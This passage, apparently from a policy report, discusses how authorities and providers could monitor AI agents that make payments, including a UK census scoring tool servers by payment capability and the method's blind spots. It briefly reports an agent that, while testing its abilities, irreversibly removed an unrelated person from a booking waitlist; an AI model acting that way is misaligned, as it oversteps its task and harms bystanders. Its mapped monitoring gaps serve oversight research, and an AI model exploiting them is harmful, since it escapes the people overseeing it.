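| The model's provider | Tool calls and approval settings across many customers | Checks outside its own product, and whether a given action was right |
| A regulator | Public tools, surveys and what firms report | Private tools and everyday use, unless it asks for the data |

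The UK has tried to give its financial authorities an earlier view. Stein's census of MCP tools was part of a collaboration between the AI Security Institute and the Bank of England, and included a trial that tracked tools able to make payments. A language model placed each server on a five-point scale:

- 0: it has nothing to do with payments.
- 1: it can only view payment information.
- 2: it can create a payment request or link, but not pay.
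- 3: it can pay through another company, such as Stripe or PayPal.
- 4: it can pay directly, for example on a blockchain.

This scale records the step from advice to action, which many market statistics leave out. Stein's count of 1,578 servers able to execute payments comes from this trial. Human reviewers agreed with the model's classifications 83% of the time on a sample, but the kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.42.

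Stein compares this method with other ways a government could watch for agents. Public tools and company websites give the earliest signs. For instance, a tool for the wallet of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and surveys of regulated firms had not yet captured such wallets when Stein wrote. Surveys take months or years longer, but a government can use them to ask important firms about private systems. Providers' usage data can be broad and precise, if the providers agree to share it. Stein therefore recommends scanning public tools early and following up with the slower methods.

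The trial has large gaps. Like the rest of the census, it cannot cover private tools or show whether anyone has used a public one. It also misses payments that agents make with general-purpose tools. The language model's instructions give a score of 0 to a server that can control a whole computer, because payments are not its focus, yet an agent could use that server to pay through a bank's website. Stein adds that the method will stop being useful if agents start building their own tools as needed.

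Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, suggests that financial infrastructure could provide "chokepoints" where authorities monitor and control agents. Monitoring payments would catch a payment whichever tool the agent used, provided the payment system could tell that an agent had made it. It would not detect actions that involve no payment, such as deleting files.

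The Bank's other sources are slower. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, a letter to a parliamentary committee, Deputy Governor Breeden (2026) lists supervision, roundtables and a survey of firms every two years. Breeden wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted agentic AI in a way that would threaten the whole system, but that the risks could grow rapidly. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets. GRIP's *Bank of England calls for agentic AI regulation* reports that Breeden has also questioned whether the existing regulatory framework is adequate. Payment tools multiplied 34-fold in little more than a year, so a survey every two years could easily miss most of a transition.

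### Who has a reason to act on a warning

The organisation using the system has the best information, but the manager who receives the warning may be the one whose costs have fallen. In the shop, reversing the changes would mean paying clerks to decide twice as many refunds. The manager has a good reason to reverse them only if wrong refunds also count against their budget.

A model provider could warn customers whose approvals have become very fast or whose agents have started making irreversible changes. It has some reason to do so, since a well-publicised accident could damage its reputation, but it also earns money when customers use its agents more. Atlassian, which sells the software that agents act on, responded to a high share of write operations by making further writes easier.

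A regulator has less of a conflict, but it usually sees the change late and has authority over only some uses. The people who could be harmed have the strongest reason to act but typically see none of the indicators. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that, while testing what it could do, removed someone with no connection to it or its user from a booking waitlist and then could not restore their place.

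These incentives are a good reason to decide what a warning will trigger before anyone gets used to the savings. The shop could name a manager outside the refund desk, set a threshold measured from the original baseline, and make every increase in the refund limit expire after two quarters unless that manager renews it. If nobody reviewed the figures, the assistant would go back to asking a clerk.
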